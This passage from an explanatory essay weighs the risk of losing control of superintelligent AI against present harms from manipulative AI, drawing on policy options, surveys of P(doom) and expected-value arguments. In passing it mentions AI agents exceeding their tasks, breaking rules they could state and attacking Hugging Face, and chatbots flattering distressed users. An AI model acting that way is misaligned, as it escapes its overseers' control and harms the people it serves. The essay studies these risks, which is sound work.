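Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity may get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligence, and that people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough. They note that Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that at least one set of leading experts must be badly wrong. This disagreement is a reason to keep studying the danger, though it doesn't establish how much to spend.

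### Which policies reduce both dangers?

To guard against a sudden catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, modelled on the rules that limit nuclear weapons. For harms that build up, she recommends many regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Some policies would help with both kinds of risk.

| Policy | Superintelligence | Manipulation |
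|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Helps: auditors can look for models that go beyond their task | Helps: auditors can test for flattery and deception |
| Incident reporting | Helps: near misses become known before a disaster | Helps: regulators can see patterns that no single victim could |
| Liability | Helps with smaller accidents | Helps: companies pay for harm they could have prevented |
| Rules triggered only by training scale | Helps: the most capable models usually need the most computing power | Helps little: small models and feeds escape |
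| Labels on synthetic media | Hardly helps: a label doesn't limit what a model can do | Helps against some fakes |

Audits help with both dangers only if auditors are allowed to look for both. An auditor who checks for bioweapons and hacking, two of the risks named in the White House accord, could approve a chatbot that flatters people in distress. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so an auditor who sees only public products would have missed them. Incident reporting is similarly limited, because a company can report only what it notices.

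Liability works less well as the harm grows, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can expect to pay only 1 percent of its worth, or $10 billion, so it has far too little financial reason to be careful. Courts can narrow the gap by making companies pay heavily for near misses, as long as someone is alive to sue and can prove who was responsible.

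Rules based on training scale miss many manipulative systems. In the EU, the duties for the most capable models normally begin at 10^25 calculations during training. The small but persuasive Llama model from the 2025 trial was trained with far fewer. A feed can also change what people believe without using a large model. Rules based on training scale still cover persuasion by the biggest models, so a regulator could combine them with rules based on what a system does.

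Labels on synthetic media are meant to counter manipulation. They can expose a fake video of a candidate if the forger doesn't remove them. But they have not been found to make AI-written arguments less persuasive, and they don't reduce the damage done by a model that breaks into a server.

Audits and labels would do little about gradual disempowerment, in which every system may work as intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that this danger has no single culprit or decisive event, so much of the response must address how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI's earnings, requiring human oversight of important decisions and measuring how many decisions people still make. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the harder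 companies and countries will try to get around it.

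## How should the two dangers be ranked?

One danger can be more pressing than another because it would do more harm, because there is less time to deal with it, or because extra effort would do more to reduce it. The ranking can depend on which of these criteria is used. Suppose a town has an old dam above it and a dangerous crossroads in the middle. The crossroads kills two people a year. The dam would kill thousands if it burst, so it may be the greater danger even if it will probably hold. How urgent it is depends on whether it could burst this winter or only in fifty years. If the council has enough money to build a roundabout at the crossroads but only to inspect the dam, the roundabout may save more lives.

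Superintelligence could do far more harm than anything manipulative AI has done so far, but nobody knows how likely that harm is. So the ranking depends partly on how unlikely a catastrophe has to be before people can ignore it.

### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price proposed the rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He chose the title of his paper *Big bang, low bar* (2024) as a slogan for the rule because he thought that even well-qualified people forget it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) similarly says that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is much worse.

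Price's main example is Challenger, the space shuttle that exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that freezing weather could make seals in the rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that the acceptable risk for AI that could wipe out humanity should be no higher than the risk in commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

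The rule also affects who has to prove what. A doctor orders tests for a patient with chest pain, although most such patients are not having a heart attack, because missing one is much worse than doing a needless test. In a criminal court, the prosecution has to prove its case because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. Price thinks extinction risk should be treated like chest pain, so that anyone who dismisses it must show that it is extremely unlikely, while those who take it seriously have much less to prove. He called it "little short of reckless" for *Nature*'s editors to dismiss the risk as fearmongering when they could not have had the expertise to rule it out.

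The medical comparison works best when an unnecessary response would do little harm, as with a test. If researchers study how a machine might escape control and find nothing to worry about, they have wasted some money. If governments ban advanced AI by mistake, they might delay a cure for a disease, and people would die because of that mistake too. Price's rule is therefore a good argument for investigating the risk, but supporters of a ban need to prove more.

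Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that the severity of an outcome tells us little about its probability, and that once extinction is considered, almost any sacrifice seems justified to avoid it. In 1942, scientists working on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it could not, and the first test went ahead three years later. The article offers this as an example of discipline, but the scientists were also following Price's rule by taking a strange idea seriously because so much was at stake. They could settle the question with physics, but nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

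### Pascal's mugging

Taken literally, Price's rule sets the bar absurdly low. A 1 in 100 chance of losing seven astronauts is an expected loss of 0.07 lives. For 8 billion people, the expected loss is the same if the probability is

0.07 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 114 billion.

Almost any frightening story would pass that test.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth believing in God. In the example, an unarmed stranger asks for the $100 in your wallet and promises to use magic to bring you $200 trillion tomorrow. You think there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. A trillionth of $200 trillion is $200, so your expected gain is more than the $100 you would hand over. If you are more sceptical, he can promise a larger sum to make up for it.

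Price accepts this objection as reasonable, and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, which the mugger lacks. But Price thinks the objection hardly applies to AI, because the people warning about it claim probabilities "very far from tiny". This reply works only if those probabilities mean something.

### What the surveys found

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports two other versions of the question, which went to different respondents. One covered only the next 100 years. The other covered only catastrophes caused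 by people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median answer was 10 percent. Such catastrophes can't be more likely than AI catastrophes of every kind, so the answers seem to depend partly on what the question brings to mind. AI Impacts' *FAQ* still describes the results as consistent, because the median was at least 5 percent for every version.

AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had risen to 10 percent and the average was 18.3 percent. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* notes that a quarter of the researchers said 1 percent or less and a quarter said 25 percent or more. Only about 10 percent of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

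Other groups have given quite different answers, partly because researchers asked them about different events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters tried for months to persuade one another. In May and June 2026 it asked its expert panel about a less extreme catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports separate answers for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

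| Who answered | Event | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | Any time | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | Any time | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% |
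| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% |

Estimates depend as much on who is asked as on which event they are asked about. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a version of the AI Impacts question to survey people who had come to a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Their median answer was about 50 percent even before the discussion began.

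Famous people's estimates vary too. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* lists Musk at 20 percent, Amodei at 10 to 25 and Hinton at 10 to 20. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts Hinton at 50 percent, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* puts him at 10 percent, potentially within a decade. Some of these differences arise because P(doom) is vague. *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out that it can refer to the next ten years or the next two hundred, and to the chance of doom overall or only if someone builds superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 40 percent chance of arriving, and a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, could honestly answer either 10 percent or 25.

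Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine tenths of them answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. They agreed much more closely than human experts do, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they all learned from much the same text.

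### Rankings of manipulation and superintelligence together

In surveys, AI researchers express more concern about manipulation than about superintelligence. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 83 percent thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77 percent thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46 percent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worries them. In that survey, 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern.

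These results are compatible with a median extinction estimate of 10 percent. People can be more concerned about deepfakes because deepfakes are already here, and still think superintelligence could do the most harm.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to rate both dangers on one scale. In late 2025 they had 272 experts rate 24 risks from AI in three rounds, sharing the experts' reasons between rounds. False information and "dangerous capabilities" were both among the five risks with the highest expected severity over the next five years. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. When they named their top three concerns, disinformation and influence got 22.1 percent and dangerous capabilities 21.6, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts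 Warn*.

The categories behind this apparent tie overlap. Saeri and colleagues' definition of dangerous capabilities includes persuasion and manipulation as well as hacking and weapons design. Their scale also puts $100 billion of financial damage at the same level as a million deaths, and has no higher level for extinction. We therefore can't use it to compare the worst outcomes of each danger, and most of the argument for ranking superintelligence first depends on that comparison.

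### Opinions and frequencies

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts P(doom) with an estimate made in 1662 by John Graunt, a London merchant. Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone with the same records could check his figure. P(doom) can't be checked this way because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to count how often it wipes out humanity.

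Narayanan and Kapoor built a fuller argument on this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Normal Tech, 2024). Insurers estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but extinction by AI has no close precedent. Astronomers estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from physics and records of thousands of smaller ones, but there is no comparable theory of technology and politics. That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people already worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, so averaging many forecasts may not remove the bias.

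A forecaster's record doesn't help much either. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an event has a one in a million chance and a forecaster says 1 percent, which is 10,000 times too high. The event almost certainly won't happen, so her penalty will be 0.01², or 0.0001 points. The penalty for a single forecast of 50 percent is 0.25 points whatever happens, which is 2,500 times as much. Someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can therefore still have an excellent record on elections and wars.

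Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these numbers to restrict people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of models, since a government should be able to explain its reasons to the people who lose out from its decisions. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. When they republished the essay in the autumn of 2026, as Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that the new estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, argues that people should examine how a catastrophe would come about instead of quoting percentages. It also argues that extinction is the wrong standard, because a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if many people survived it.

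Price answers that people often have to act on rough estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. NASA had no large trials to go on before Challenger, and its managers' and engineers' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of a thousand. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, two had been lost in 135 flights, so the engineers had been about right. But it took all those flights to confirm their estimate, and humanity can't repeat the experiment that many times.

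Smaller disasters may help test forecasts of larger ones. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI forecasters predict losses ranging from a thousand deaths to a tenth of the world's population, so that the smaller predictions can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such events prove much more or less common than forecasters expect, people should adjust how much they trust the forecasters. However, titotal warns in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that deaths caused by today's AI may reveal little about the future systems people fear.

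The critics are right that "10 percent" should not be read like a lottery's odds. Hinton said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to Harford. But the same ignorance makes it hard to defend a figure of one in a billion. A reader of Normal Tech likewise asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions were unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk. A weaker form of Price's reply to the mugging objection still holds. The estimates don't establish that the risk is 10 percent, but many people who know the field well find that figure plausible and, unlike the mugger, can point to reasons, such as agents that broke rules they were able to state.

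### What would extra effort achieve?

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that superintelligence will kill all 8 billion people, and a research programme would reduce that risk by one part in a million, from 5 percent to 4.999995. The expected number of lives saved is

0.05 × 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 400.

Suppose also that some present danger will kill 40,000 people, about as many as die on American roads in a year. A programme that costs the same as the research and prevents 1 percent of those deaths also saves 400 lives. If the risk from superintelligence is only 0.1 percent, the research saves 8 lives, and the other programme saves fifty times as many.

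The result depends as much on how far the programme reduces the probability of catastrophe as on the probability itself.

| Chance of catastrophe | Removes a billionth of the risk | Removes a millionth | Removes a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 lives | 800 | 800,000 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 400 | 400,000 |
| 0.38% | 0.03 | 30 | 30,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 8 | 8,000 |

The number of lives changes a hundredfold from the top of a column to the bottom, and a millionfold from the left of a row to the right. People have argued at length about which row we are in, but nobody has measured which column any programme belongs in. Researchers can test whether a new training method makes a model less likely to break into other systems, but they can't yet say how much that changes the chance of losing control of a far more capable model years later. Some programmes could even increase the risk they are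 meant to reduce. Warnings about AI may have done this, if Marcus is right that they made governments want it more.

Saeri and colleagues' experts guessed that, even with practical countermeasures in place, five of the 24 risks would each have more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The five included dangerous capabilities but not false information. This is some reason to think that false information is easier to reduce, but the experts were judging whole packages of measures, not what an extra million dollars would buy.

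The calculation also counts only deaths. Nobody has shown that manipulative AI kills anything like 40,000 people a year. Its known harms are mostly stolen money, humiliation and distorted beliefs, and people will disagree about how many of those are as bad as one death. The 5 percent median in the 2023 survey includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, so multiplying it by 8 billion overstates the expected deaths from superintelligence.

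Even when both programmes save 400 expected lives, they differ greatly in how likely they are to save anyone. The present-day programme will almost certainly save about 400 people. The research has a 1 in 20 million chance of preventing the catastrophe (0.05 × 0.000001), and otherwise it saves nobody. Price dismissed the Pascal's mugging objection because the overall risk is large, but the objection still applies to an individual programme, whose chance of making the difference is tiny. One answer is that many useful acts are like this. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, but it would be a mistake for everyone to stay at home. This is a good answer if many research programmes together would reduce the risk substantially, but again, nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether they would.

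Funders can split their money between the two dangers. The first few researchers on a problem usually find the easiest ways to make progress, so later researchers tend to add less. A funder who starts with whichever danger seems the better one to fund may therefore do best to switch some money to the other before long. Price also recommends working on both, partly because early decisions about how to govern AI may limit what people can do later.

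### Reasons to put present harms first

People who work on present harms know who the victims are. A girl whose classmates shared a fake nude picture of her can say what happened, what would have helped and whether the new law got the picture removed. This feedback lets people abandon methods that fail. Stray and colleagues needed only months to learn what reordering people's feeds would and wouldn't change. Someone who tries to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened may spend a career on a method that doesn't work and never find out.

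A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, objected to ranking dangers by multiplying their probability by the possible loss. If the loss is close to infinite, the reader argued, the exact probability hardly matters, and we could end up putting every spare resource into AI research while tens of millions of people die of malaria. The reader preferred measures with known success rates. This is reasonable, because multiplying uncertain estimates doesn't make them more certain. But the same preference would have counted against preparing in 2019 for a new pandemic.

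Another argument concerns justice. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times (*If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, 2026) that the people who carry most of the risk from AI are not making the decisions, and she compared AI companies to bankers before the 2008 crash. Saeri and colleagues' experts similarly rated users and the public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments as the most responsible for dealing with them. But the argument applies to superintelligence at least as much as to deepfakes, since hardly anyone has agreed to the risk of extinction.

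Present victims also have a claim to redress, which future victims don't yet have. A man arrested because software confused him with someone else is owed an apology and compensation, even if the money could save more lives elsewhere. But his claim is against the police, and perhaps the company that sold the software. It doesn't show that a charity or research council with no part in his arrest should spend its next million on harms from facial recognition instead of loss of control.

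### Reasons to put superintelligence first

If a government ignores voice-cloning fraud until 2030, thousands of people will lose money they may never get back, but the government can still act then and will know more about what works. If people lose control of a superintelligence, it may be too late for anyone to act. According to this argument from irreversibility, the lack of feedback is a reason to start early, because people may have no chance to learn from a mistake. Some present harms are irreversible too, above all deaths, but society survives them and can still protect others.

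*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The lack of time matters because preparation takes years. Suppose researchers need eight years to develop a reliable way of controlling a superintelligence. If they start in 2027, they finish in 2035, and if they start in 2030, they finish in 2038. If superintelligence arrives in 2036, the later start is too late. If it arrives in 2050, the delay does no harm and may even help, because researchers in 2030 will know more about the kind of machine they have to control. If it arrives in 2029, neither start is early enough, and only slowing AI development would give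 them enough time. A very early date is therefore a better argument for a pause than for long-term research.

Many people associate concern about extinction with longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important things we can do. Longtermists point out that the people who could live over the next million years vastly outnumber those alive today, so preventing extinction would be worth a great deal even if the risk were tiny. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* recalls that many people rejected this as "mathematical blackmail", and that campaigners then began to stress that the risk was not tiny. Another comment there notes with some suspicion that estimates of P(doom) tended to rise after the older argument failed, but grants that AI had also changed.

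If superintelligence is near, the newer argument doesn't depend on concern for the distant future, because it applies even to someone who cares only about her own life. A 30-year-old American has a one or two percent chance of dying from any cause in the next ten years, and about a 0.1 percent chance of dying in a road accident. If Hubinger is right that AI has more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, it is a bigger threat to her life than everything else combined. If the chance is 0.1 percent, AI is about as likely to kill her as a road accident, a risk that governments spend a lot of money to reduce.

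The date matters to this argument because most people alive today will have died by 2100, so a catastrophe in that year would mainly kill people who haven't been born yet. Worrying about it requires caring about your grandchildren's generation, which most people do without being longtermists.
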